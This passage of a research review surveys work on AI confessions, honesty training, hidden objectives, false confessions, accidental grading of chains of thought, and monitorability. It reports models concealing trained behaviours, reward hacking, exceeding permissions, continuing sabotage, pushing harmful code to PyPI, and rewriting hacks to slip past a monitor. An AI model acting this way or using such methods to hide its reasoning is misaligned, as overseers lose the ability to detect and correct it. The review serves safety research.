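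Wu pointed out that the training judge could still have affected the results because it tended to give longer confessions higher scores, though the researchers had observed this only as a correlation. A longer confession mentions more possible faults, so the evaluation judge has more chances to find the one it is looking for. If this explained the improvement, the trained model should also have seemed to confess more often to things it had not done, and on some evaluations it did so slightly more often.

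Such false confessions can be detailed. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a control model that learned from a harmless teacher. When asked directly about hidden goals, it "confessed" to specific, sinister-sounding ones that matched no behaviour the researchers had trained into their other models. Most of the details came from the wording of the question.

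Higher recall alone therefore cannot show whether confessions have become more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained model confesses to 70% of its misbehaviour with a false-positive rate of 5%, and that training raises recall to 85%. If the false-positive rate stays at 5%, the confessions have become more informative. If it rises to 12%, the model may just confess more readily. The g-mean² score rises in both cases, from about 0.67 to 0.81 in the first and to 0.75 in the second. A fairer comparison would prompt the untrained model to confess more readily until its false-positive rate also reached 12%, and then compare the two models' recall.

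More thorough confessions would still be useful. Wu argues that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest. Wu also does not rule out that honesty improved. The distinction between thoroughness and honesty matters most when a model knows it has misbehaved and has a reason to hide it, because being more thorough would not make that model confess.

The two sides also disagree about the word-count experiment. Wu sees it as a realistic case in which a model learned to mislead the judge with its answers, yet confession training still made its confessions more honest. The OpenAI researchers did not train a comparison model on the same tasks without the confession reward. They expect that such a model's confessions would not have improved. Marks weakly expects that the confessions would have improved anyway, because in his own unpublished experiments he has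 seen no sign that models become less open about hacks as they learn to hack. The researchers said they would consider training a comparison model, but that it would be cumbersome for technical reasons.

That comparison would show whether the confession reward caused the improvement. Other controls could help to show what kind of improvement it was:

| Control | If the model became more honest | If it became more thorough | If it only fits the judge better |
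|---|---|---|---|
| Start with a model that knowingly denies its misbehaviour | Denials become rare | Most denials remain | Denials become rare only where the judge would see through them |
| Tell the untrained model to check every objective and write at the same length | The trained model stays ahead | The untrained model catches up | The trained model stays ahead only with similar judges |
| Compare recall at the same false-positive rate | Recall is higher | Recall is higher | Recall is about the same |

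Marks also suggests having the user ask for the confession in an ordinary follow-up question. This would show whether the special format contributes anything or the model has become more forthcoming in general.

Researchers have already built models that would suit the first control. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes 13 models, each trained to hide a behaviour, such as dodging requests for meat recipes. The models discuss the behaviour in their chains of thought but deny it when asked, so they have access to the truth when they lie. In *AuditBench* (2026), models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours admitted to it less often after further training against confessing. If confession training made such models admit the truth about behaviours that the training had not covered, greater thoroughness would be a poor explanation. Even then, lies deliberately trained into a model may be easier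 or harder to remove than lies that arise in ordinary training.

A small replication offers some evidence for the thoroughness explanation. A researcher who writes as abhishuoza trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write five sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. A smaller model judged the answers and, as in OpenAI's experiment, made somewhat more mistakes as training went on. Across 100 training steps, the confessions became more honest, although Qwen3-8B never met the word counts in more than 10% of its answers.

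The replication does not test whether a weak judge is enough to reward honesty, because a program counted the words and the confession reward depended on the true result. abhishuoza also failed to get the model to discover the hack by itself, and instead told it in the prompt to write each sentence's word count in brackets. Even before training, the model usually wrote the requested number instead of the real one.

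The replication also pressured the model to lie, using instructions placed before the task. The confessions stayed honest when the model was told that a reviewer liked confident answers, or that failed answers would count against its score. When the model was ordered to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it admitted only about 3% of its failures, and confession training made no difference.

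In a further test, abhishuoza told several models without confession training to number every word in their reasoning before writing the confession. Most of the wrong confessions disappeared. The models had apparently been wrong because they had not counted, and a more detailed prompt corrected this without any reward for honesty. The instruction might also have worked by revealing that the reviewer could check the counts, which could deter a model that would otherwise lie. abhishuoza considers this unlikely in models of this size but possible in much more advanced ones.

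## Experiments that teach admission by example

Confession training needs a judge that can recognise an honest account. A simpler method is to write honest self-reports in advance and train the model to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning, which makes each token of the examples more likely. As with DPO, the model has little chance to learn which lies a judge would believe.

Developers can write honest self-reports only for cases where they already know the truth. They then have to hope that the model will be as honest about things the developers don't know. A model might reproduce the examples because it has become more willing to tell the truth, or because it has learned to give a certain kind of reply to a certain kind of question. To find out which, researchers have to question the model about topics very different from those in the examples.

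### From trivia to hidden objectives

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. Each of 385 questions appeared twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. In one pair, the user asks for the term for the death of cells through injury or disease. After answering "necrosis", the model confirms that it told the truth, and after answering "apoptosis", it admits that it did not.

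The researchers trained the model on both halves of each conversation, so it learned both to make mistakes and to admit them. On new questions of the same kind, it gave a false answer 39% of the time and was right about whether its answers were true 96% of the time.

They then tested it on four much longer tasks, lasting 20 to 150 turns. Besides the user's request, the model's instructions contained a hidden objective and an order to keep it confidential. In one task, the model arranged travel for a group and had to book only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. In the other two, it posed as a tutor and tried to get the student's email address or send the student a suspicious link. For comparison, the model also did each task without a hidden objective.

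After each task, the researchers asked the model to choose between a statement that it had a secret objective and a statement that it did not. The original GPT-4.1 denied having one every time. The trained model nearly always admitted to having a secret objective when it had one, and wrongly claimed to have one in at most 1% of trials.

Li and colleagues summarise this with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of confessions that are true:

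F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a model confesses in 194 of 200 trials with a hidden objective and in 2 of 200 without one (invented numbers). Its recall is 0.97, its precision is 194 ÷ 196 = 0.99, and its F1 score is 0.98. The trained model also averaged 0.98 across the four tasks, while the original model scored 0. A model that always confessed would still score 0.67 when half the trials involve a hidden objective, so a high F1 score means little without a low false-positive rate.

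The training data probably helped keep false confessions rare. Half of the examples showed a correct answer followed by "yes, that was true", so a model that learned to confess every time would have got half of them wrong.

The researchers also tried to find out what each objective was. They split it into three details, such as the name of the airline, and asked four questions in a fixed order, starting with the choice between statements and ending with open questions. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. In a harder version, the instructions also gave the model an innocent cover story to offer if it let something slip. This made no difference on three of the four tasks.

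Training changed only what the model admitted. The model completed the hidden objectives about as often as before, and a monitor that read the transcripts still nearly always missed them.

### What the model was confessing to

The hidden objectives were in the model's instructions, so it could report them by rereading those instructions. It also admitted to objectives it had failed to carry out. These confessions therefore reveal what someone told the model to do, and the model could make them without any insight into its own workings.

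Li and colleagues also showed the trained model transcripts from the original GPT-4.1 and questioned it as if it had done the tasks itself. The trained model detected hidden objectives only slightly less well than it had in its own transcripts, though it recovered fewer details and was now misled by cover stories. Much of what looks like self-report could therefore be the model candidly describing instructions it reads in a transcript, even if they were given to another model. This would let a developer keep the trained copy for questioning and leave the working model unchanged.

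Confessing also required the model to disobey an instruction. In a separate test where the system's instructions conflicted with the user's, the original model followed the system's instructions 72% of the time and the trained model 61%. Li and colleagues think this weaker obedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause. An 11-point drop seems too small to explain a change from no admissions to almost complete disclosure. They still recommend tests in which a model can be honest without disobeying an instruction.

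### Why the model had to make the mistakes itself

In one control, the researchers trained the model only on the admissions, so it did not learn to produce the wrong answers that were still in the conversations. Detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of the four. When the researchers added an instruction to answer falsely, which made the mistakes more like the model's own, some of the effect returned.

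GPT-4.1 was already honest about trivia, which probably explains the result. Before training, it judged the truth of its answers correctly 99% of the time, so examples of honest admissions had almost nothing to correct. Training it to give wrong answers without the admissions lowered that accuracy to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. The full training therefore seems to have both made the model less honest about trivia and corrected this, and the correction carried over to hidden objectives. This fits Marks's argument that training like OpenAI's confessions improves honesty only where the model would otherwise have lied.

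If the model had only learned a form of words, the control should have worked about as well as the full training, since it used the same questions and the same admissions. A second experiment makes this point more directly. The researchers chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, and took that answer to be what the model believed. They built two sets of conversations that differed only in the final verdict:

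| Answer in the conversation | Verdict that follows the truth | Verdict that follows the model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer, which the model thinks is wrong | "Yes, that was true" | "No, that was false" |
| The wrong answer, which the model thinks is right | "No, that was false" | "Yes, that was true" |

Training the model on verdicts that matched the truth did little to make it reveal hidden objectives. Training it on verdicts that matched its own beliefs worked much better, although not as well as training it on the original easy questions. Both sets of verdicts used the same format, so the difference seems to come from whether the model learns to report what it believes.

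Developers who label admissions using an answer key can undermine honesty training, because wherever the model is sincerely mistaken, training on the key teaches it to assert something it thinks is false. Such labels would also favour a reporter like Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, which repeats the labeller's view.

Li and colleagues also tried to get confessions from a different model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, without any training. They began its reply with words such as "My secret objective is" and let it continue. This recovered every detail on all four tasks. But when the model had a cover story, the share of true details fell by 40–48% on three of the tasks, and the cover story came up in at least 97% of trials. The model often invented further details for it.

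### A channel reserved for honesty

If training can make a model more honest in general, it might also make one part of its output always honest. Chains of thought suggest this is possible, since models have planned hacks openly in their reasoning and then presented the result as ordinary work. OpenAI's confessions are one attempt to create such a part on purpose.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared ways of making models tell the truth. They assembled varied settings in which models lie, which they define as producing statements the model believes to be false. The best involved training on general examples of honesty and prompts that encouraged it.

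One kind of example was an honest self-report given in an ordinary follow-up answer. Training on these raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings unlike the training data, which still left the models dishonest in nearly half of cases. In three of the five settings, researchers had trained the models to lie about a subject unrelated to the self-reports, so learning to be honest about one thing made the models less likely to lie about another. Unlike Li and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers did not train the models to make the mistakes they then admitted.

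The honest-only channel was a marked block of text that the model filled in after its answer. Wang and colleagues never trained the model to write anything untrue in it. To help the model treat the block as separate, they tried giving it a style unlike an ordinary assistant's. They also tried training the model to lie in its normal answers to the same questions it answered truthfully in the block.

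None of these variants did better than simply training the model to be more honest in general and adding the marked block only during testing. Models also repeated their real lies in the block. A model trained to conceal a fact in its ordinary answers also concealed it in the block, even though the block was reserved for the truth.

The models could write honest text in the block about the subjects they were trained on, but the block did not make them honest about other subjects. A model that had learned a rule such as "whatever goes in this block must be true" should have applied it to new subjects too. Answers in the ordinary format improved because the models had changed how they answered generally, and the special format added no measurable improvement.

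A separate channel is useful as evidence only if its errors differ from those of the main answer. If the model tells the same lie in both, a developer who compares them will see them agree and may trust the lie more. A confession that sounds frank about small faults could have the same effect.

The result doesn't rule out honest channels. Chains of thought have undergone far more training than this block, under different pressures. But researchers have to test a new channel's honesty on subjects the model would otherwise lie about, even if every training example was true.

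### Reports on what a model has learned

A behaviour acquired in training is harder for a model to report than one written in the prompt, because the model has no text to reread. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, try to get models to report such behaviours by adding an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to an otherwise unchanged model.

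They first look for an internal trace of the behaviour. They run the model on up to 500 examples from the data that taught it the behaviour and on the same number of ordinary prompts, and record its activations just before it begins to answer. The difference between the average activations for the two sets is a direction, v, which should represent what the model learned from the data.

They then train the adapter on 37 general questions, such as whether there is anything unusual about how the model responds. Each comes with the opening of a reply, for example: "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". None of the questions mentions a particular behaviour. The training minimises a loss with three parts:

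loss = imitation + alignment + 10 × coherence

The imitation term keeps the model writing normal replies. The alignment term pushes the activations behind the reply, h, towards the behaviour's direction:

alignment = max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The penalty is 0.15 at a cosine of 0.05 and zero at 0.2 or above. The researchers average the penalty over several layers of the model. They include the coherence term because a model that has learned to switch into French might otherwise write in French instead of reporting that it does so. Removing any of the three terms ruined the reports, and so did replacing v with a random direction.

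Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each version 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour. For comparison, they used introspection adapters, an earlier method that trains one adapter on many models with known behaviours and then applies it to new models.

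| | Task-specific adapter | Earlier, general adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Average hit rate | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Answers that claim a wrong behaviour | 29% | 59% |
| Broad reports, model trained on false trivia | 420 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Broad reports, model trained on German city names | 13 of 500 | 37 of 500 |

The hit rate is generous, since a model that described the right behaviour in only one answer out of five would score about 0.67. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour in advance has to decide which answers to believe. The general adapter was especially misleading. On two of the models where it never or almost never found the real behaviour, at least 99% of its answers confidently described a different one.

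The last two rows of the table concern reports that go beyond the training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained one model only to answer trivia questions wrongly, for example by naming Paris as the capital of Latvia, but it also began to make false statements in answer to other questions. A narrow report repeats something like the trivia, while a broad one describes the wider tendency, as in "I tend to say things that are not true". Another model, trained only to name former German cities, began to bring up German nationalism and the Nazi era. The task-specific adapter reported less of this wider behavior than the general one did.

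The figure of 420 comes from a language model acting as judge. When independent raters checked a sample, they agreed with the judge on only about 30% of the reports it had labeled broad. If the same share held for the trivia model, about 126 of its 500 answers would be broad reports, or about 25% instead of 84%. The general adapter stayed at zero on this model after the raters' corrections, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the absolute number.

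Some evidence also suggests that the reports follow what the model has learned, not just what was in its data. The researchers tested a model at five stages of training as it learned to answer in French after a hidden trigger. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had barely learned to do this, although it had already seen much of the data. The hit rate was above 0.5 once the behaviour had emerged.

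Reports that described the behaviour correctly often gave a made-up trigger for it, for instance that the model switches to French when someone greets it in Spanish. An auditor who tried that greeting and saw no switch might wrongly dismiss the whole report.

The method does not depend on the model's tendency to confess, because the adapter imposes a learned direction on whatever the model writes. But it needs the training data, and Kutsyk and Zieliński tested it only on behaviours taught by imitation, not on those that arise in reinforcement learning.

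### Confessions with nothing behind them

False confessions, in which a model admits to something that isn't true of it, are the clearest evidence that a model can sound honest about its behaviour without being honest. Researchers can easily test for them by questioning a model that nobody has trained to misbehave.

*Did you lie?*, a paper from UK AISI, tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta that many other researchers have used to build models with hidden behaviours. The model was asked 40 questions about each of four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations or withholding help to protect animals. It confessed to each trait in 7 or 8 of the 40 cases. Two newer Qwen models confessed at most once in 40.

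Llama's answers also depended heavily on wording. It answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked whether it had a "secret objective". A version of Llama trained to have a hidden objective gave the same two answers, so neither question could distinguish the two models. The trained version also claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world, which it did not have.

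The ordinary Llama made false confessions without any training to confess, so the weakness was already there. That makes the model a poor starting point for experiments on admission. A rise in confessions might come from a greater tendency to say yes, and a failure to confess might mean that the model can't identify what it has learned.

The way someone asks can make the problem of false confessions much worse. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, the control model confessed to sinister goals that nobody had given it. Asked what it would admit if honesty had no consequences, it claimed to put copying itself and gathering data ahead of helping users. The prompt forbade it to deny having a goal, which ruled out the truthful answer that it had no such goal.

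The researchers then gave samples of the answers to another model acting as an auditor, without telling it what to look for. Given 50 answers, the auditor correctly concluded in only 18% of cases that the control model had no hidden behaviour. For the ordinary Llama under the same prompt, the figure was 8%. It rose to about 50% with two other prompts that put less pressure on the model.

False confessions to particular behaviours were less common. When the researchers scored the control model's answers against the 14 behaviours they had studied in other models, it appeared to confess to each of 12 behaviours at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, a bias towards self-promotion and a wish to make users emotionally attached, the rate reached 16.5%. Vague goals about engaging users are easy to mistake for either one.

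A lie detector may not reliably separate true confessions from false ones. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), detectors trained on examples of models' lies barely beat untrained models with a suitable prompt on unfamiliar cases, and larger untrained models often did better than the trained detectors. A false confession also may not be a lie, because the model may have no accurate belief about itself to contradict.

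### How often a confession is true

Even a modest rate of false confessions causes trouble if misbehaving models are rare. Suppose that a developer questions 1,000 models, of which 5% are guilty of some hidden misbehaviour. Guilty models confess 90% of the time and innocent ones 20% of the time. Then 45 of the 50 guilty models confess, but so do 190 of the 950 innocent ones:

share of confessions that are true = 45 ÷ (45 + 190) = 19%

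Only about one confession in five is true. That share depends mostly on the false-confession rate. The table keeps the other assumptions the same and uses false-confession rates close to those in the experiments. The experimental rates come from quite different questions, so they give only a sense of scale.

| False-confession rate | Similar to | False confessions | Share of confessions that are true |
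|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Trained GPT-4.1, at worst | about 10 | 83% |
| 2.5% | Qwen models, at worst | about 24 | 65% |
| 20% | Llama, at worst | 190 | 19% |
| 82% | Control model forbidden to deny a goal | 779 | 5% |

In the last row, a confession gives the developer no new information. The first row shows why the results of Li and colleagues would look less impressive in use. Half of their trials involved a hidden objective, so at the rates in the earlier F1 example, 99% of confessions would be true. If only 5% of models were guilty, the same rates would make about 84% of confessions true.

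Training that makes models more willing to confess can therefore make each confession less informative. If it raised the confession rate from 90% to 98% among guilty models and from 20% to 40% among innocent ones, the developer would catch four more guilty models and wrongly suspect 190 more innocent ones. The share of confessions that were true would fall from 19% to 11%.

At the original rates, a denial would be a more reliable sign of innocence than a confession is of guilt. Only 5 of the 765 models that deny any misbehaviour (0.7%) would be guilty. But this assumes that guilty models in general confess 90% of the time. A model that has learned to conceal something may confess far less often than the models on which researchers measured that rate, which would make its denial much weaker evidence of innocence.

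Asking twice would help if the errors were independent. About 40 guilty models and 38 innocent ones would then confess both times, so roughly half of the repeated confessions would be true. Llama's answers suggest that the errors are not independent, since the guilty and innocent versions gave the same yes-or-no answer to each wording. Checking the model's conduct gives the developer a different kind of evidence, and a confession is most useful when it is specific enough to suggest what to check.

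## What is known of deployed models

Outside researchers can rarely run controlled training experiments on deployed models, so they depend on what developers disclose about training and on tests of the finished models. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they avoid training directly on what a model writes in its chain of thought, but both have since found that they accidentally did so in some of their training.

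### Rewards that saw the reasoning

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to a small group of customers. A technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected episodes came from operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths tasks. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

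In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research describes the error as part of a pattern that includes two earlier cases. One was a separate error in Opus 4.6, which exposed less than 0.01% of samples, but near the end of training, when it could still have influenced the model's behaviour.

The other case, Claude Opus 4, seems to have come from confusion about priorities. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot report on that model's risks and had it reviewed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. Staff had misunderstood one another about this and noticed only when METR asked. Anthropic said the exercise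 prompted changes meant to make its models' reasoning more faithful and monitorable, but the errors in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came later.

The table lists the reported figures, including one for an OpenAI model. The figure for Opus 4.7 comes from a reader's comment on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*. The figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes from a summary, on the brokerage site Webull, of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to the summary, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

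| Model | Training in which the reward could see the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first error | less than 0.01% of samples |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, later error | about 8% of episodes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% of episodes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% of episodes |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | at least 2.7% of episodes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | up to 1.5% of episodes |

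Exposed reasoning matters only if it changes the reward. One reader of Redwood's post argued that it could not have changed the reward here, because the reward for an office task should depend only on whether the model completed it. Another replied that a reward model would probably penalise a visible plan to cheat, even if it was meant to judge only the result. Anthropic's account supports the second reader's view. Reward models received the reasoning in some episodes, and Anthropic accepts that this put some pressure on the reasoning. The company does not know whether the pressure significantly affected the final model.

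Redwood Research thinks Anthropic could have caught the larger error by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward. If 8% of inputs contain a chain of thought, the chance of finding none in 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the earlier, smaller error. A more thorough test would be to alter only the reasoning in many attempts and check whether the reward changed. Redwood guesses that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It also concedes that Anthropic's safety case for these models does not rely much on reading their reasoning, so the errors may not be typical of the company's safety work.

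### What OpenAI could rule out

A Redwood Research post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping chains of thought out of the reward. OpenAI later built a system to detect when graders (language models acting as judges) receive chains of thought, ran it over past training, and found that some graders had received those of recent models. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's argument that this probably did little harm.

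OpenAI compared graders that saw the chain of thought with graders that did not. The two kinds of grader disagreed about as often as two graders that could not see it but had slightly different prompts. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

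Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and felt that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. But both tests could miss a small effect. Two graders might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, so the comparison could not rule out that the reasoning had changed 1% of verdicts.

The reviewer describes how such a small effect might still matter. In the reviewer's example, a model mentions a power-seeking aim in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. If 1.5% of all attempts are affected, the model would be penalized in 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) In a very large training run, that might be enough to teach the model not to mention the aim. Its monitorability score would stay the same, because the rest of its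 reasoning would be as open as before.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. Nearly all of them had more affected samples than any of the released models. The properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties, but pointed out that training might change rare remarks about misaligned aims faster or slower.

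The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, the chain of thought would probably reveal an attempt by the model to do damage. But the suppression would have removed an early sign that the model's aims were wrong.

### Whether the errors made Claude less open

Ryan Greenblatt, who contributed to Redwood Research's criticism of Anthropic, thinks that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models. He guesses that Anthropic's training is largely responsible but that the accidental exposure is not the main cause. In his view, Claude does not distinguish sharply between its chain of thought and its answer, and sometimes reasons in the answer, so training on answers would also affect its reasoning. Some of the examples Anthropic uses to start a model off may also show a model that clearly reasoned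 about something without writing it down.

Anthropic's account makes this kind of inheritance plausible. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. According to Anthropic, this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

To test Greenblatt's guess, Anthropic would need a second Mythos Preview, trained the same way except that the reward never depended on the chain of thought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's model mentions a hint in 60% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, while Mythos Preview does so in 40%. If the second Mythos Preview reached 42%, the error would explain only 2 of the 20 points, whereas at 58% it would explain 18. Without that second model, the 40% is consistent with either explanation.

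The models that outsiders can compare differ in too many other ways to isolate a cause. Claude and OpenAI's models differ in their data, their tasks and how their developers reward answers. Even among Claude models, the presence of the training error does not fully explain differences in behaviour. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which models continued transcripts that already contained small acts compromising research. When Mythos Preview carried on with the sabotage, its outputs departed from its reasoning much more often than those of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, although all three had the same training error.

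The error affected far less of Opus 4.8's training than of Opus 4.7's. The reader who supplied the figure for Opus 4.7 reported that the reduction made no significant difference to how often the model completed a secret task undetected, or to its results on a set of monitorability tests. But Opus 4.8 also differed in other ways, and it may have inherited habits from its predecessors.

Another reader suggested comparing the areas where the error occurred with software engineering, where it did not. This would remove the differences between models, but the areas differ anyway, and the comparison would miss any effect that had spread to all of the model's reasoning. Even comparing the model with a retrained copy would leave some doubt, because two runs with the same reward can produce quite different reasoning, as Yan and Hewitt saw in their programming task. A small difference might therefore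 be due to chance.

### Controlling the chain of thought on request

A model might also deliberately hide its reasoning when it knows that someone is reading it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tests a simpler version of this ability. The researchers added an instruction about the chain of thought to problems from existing benchmarks. For example, a model might be told to use only lower-case letters, avoid certain relevant words, or add a given word to every sentence. They measured *controllability*, the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

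On more than 13,000 of these tasks, 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They usually understood the instruction, and many noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued to do so.

The low scores are reassuring because hiding a plan should be harder than avoiding capital letters. The model would have to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning and still act on them. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly, and longer reasoning lowered them. In one small open model, reinforcement learning on maths cut the score more than tenfold. Larger models scored somewhat higher than smaller ones.

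A model's control over its wording may differ from its control over what it reveals about its aims, and the study measured only a few kinds of instruction. A low score also does not prevent training from selecting against incriminating thoughts. Training made such thoughts rare in the agent that Baker and colleagues penalised, and this did not require the agent to be able to edit its reasoning on request. OpenAI acknowledges that direct pressure on chains of thought could reduce monitorability even while controllability stays low. It repeated its commitment not to apply such pressure and promised to report monitorability and controllability for future frontier models.

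In a test closer to the actual danger, Anthropic has a model try to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When Mythos Preview wrote long chains of thought, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change and thinks it plausible that the training error contributed. The test may understate the risk, because a model may be more likely to reveal a secret written in its prompt than a hidden aim it acquired in training.

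OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had more control over its chain of thought. The trade outlet Forkast gives controllability scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. If those figures are comparable with the earlier study's, Astra scored about four times as high as the highest-scoring model in that study, and low scores no longer offer reassurance about OpenAI's most capable released model.

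Training may not have caused either change, because the architecture changed as well. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run their computation through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a token. This could reduce a model's need to reason in writing, and that need is one of the two reasons Korbak and colleagues gave for expecting chains of thought to be informative. Several safety experts told Fortune they were worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further.

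### What flags and admissions can show

OpenAI also tested Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The flag count alone cannot show whether Astra misbehaved less or the monitor caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol, the share caught would have had to fall by about half. OpenAI's monitoring covers actions as well as reasoning, so the share need not have fallen that far, and OpenAI reports that separate evaluations also found Astra better behaved.

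Developers can estimate a monitor's recall by testing it on known misbehaviour. When Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on realistic reward hacks, the monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. One hack it did not reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader accepted it. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks the monitor had caught. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the alarm threshold. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below it. Anthropic considers that second test unrealistically hard because it does not train against the monitor.

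Anthropic also trained Mythos Preview to admit some kinds of misconduct. In early internal use, the model had sometimes exceeded its permissions or removed obstacles destructively, so Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this. Some tasks began with the misconduct already in the transcript, and the model had to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse. These tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, so hiding the misconduct better would earn nothing extra. This removes the advantage that lets hidden hacks spread. But the model was admitting to acts it had not chosen, and Khullar and colleagues found that models can judge such acts more strictly than their own. Good results on these tasks would therefore be weak evidence that the model admits its own misconduct.

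Even a detailed chain of thought can be hard to interpret. In a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to get harmful code onto PyPI, a public site that supplies most software written in Python. Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The model may have misread the evidence, or it may have learned that calling a situation a simulation lets it carry on with the task, in which case the remark would be an excuse rather than the reason. Researchers could rerun the task with increasingly strong evidence that the internet was real. If the model eventually stopped, the belief was probably guiding its actions. If it carried on, researchers could learn little from its stated belief about why it acted.

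## Proposed remedies and the dispute over training on signs of honesty

A monitor can use a model's chain of thought only if what the model writes there is connected to what it does next. Prover-verifier games, confessions and the mitigations for output-only judges do not reward that connection. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reward it without using a monitor's verdict or labelled examples of misbehaviour.

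### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

For each prompt, the model makes several attempts, each with a chain of thought and an output such as an answer or a program. The researchers then use the model's own probabilities to calculate how likely each output is after its own reasoning and after the reasoning from the other attempts:

reward = [ln(probability of the output after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability of the output after all the sampled reasoning)] ÷ number of tokens in the output

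The average includes the output's own reasoning. With two attempts, the calculation looks like this:

| Probability after its own reasoning | Probability after the other reasoning | Score before dividing by length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = −0.92 |

The score before division, averaged over many attempts, estimates the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known.

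Suppose a model rigs the tests in half of its attempts and solves the task in the other half, but writes the same bland paragraph as its chain of thought every time. The paragraph makes a rigged program no more likely than an honest one, so it scores 0. A chain of thought that includes the plan to rig the tests earns a reward, because it makes the rigged program much more likely than the other chains of thought do. One that works through a real solution earns a reward for making that solution more likely. Computing the score doesn't require judging whether rigging is wrong, so the method could also help with misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

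According to Anwar and colleagues, earlier work that rewarded models when a monitor judged them correctly brought only limited and inconsistent gains. This may be because a yes-or-no verdict gives the model little information about how to change its reasoning.

The reward works only if the outputs vary somewhat. If a model rigs every attempt the same way, the rigged program is equally likely after any of the sampled reasoning, so the model gets no reward for announcing the rigging. Yan and Hewitt's models learned such uniform habits, such as writing at length regardless of the prompt, and the reward might do little to make the models mention them.

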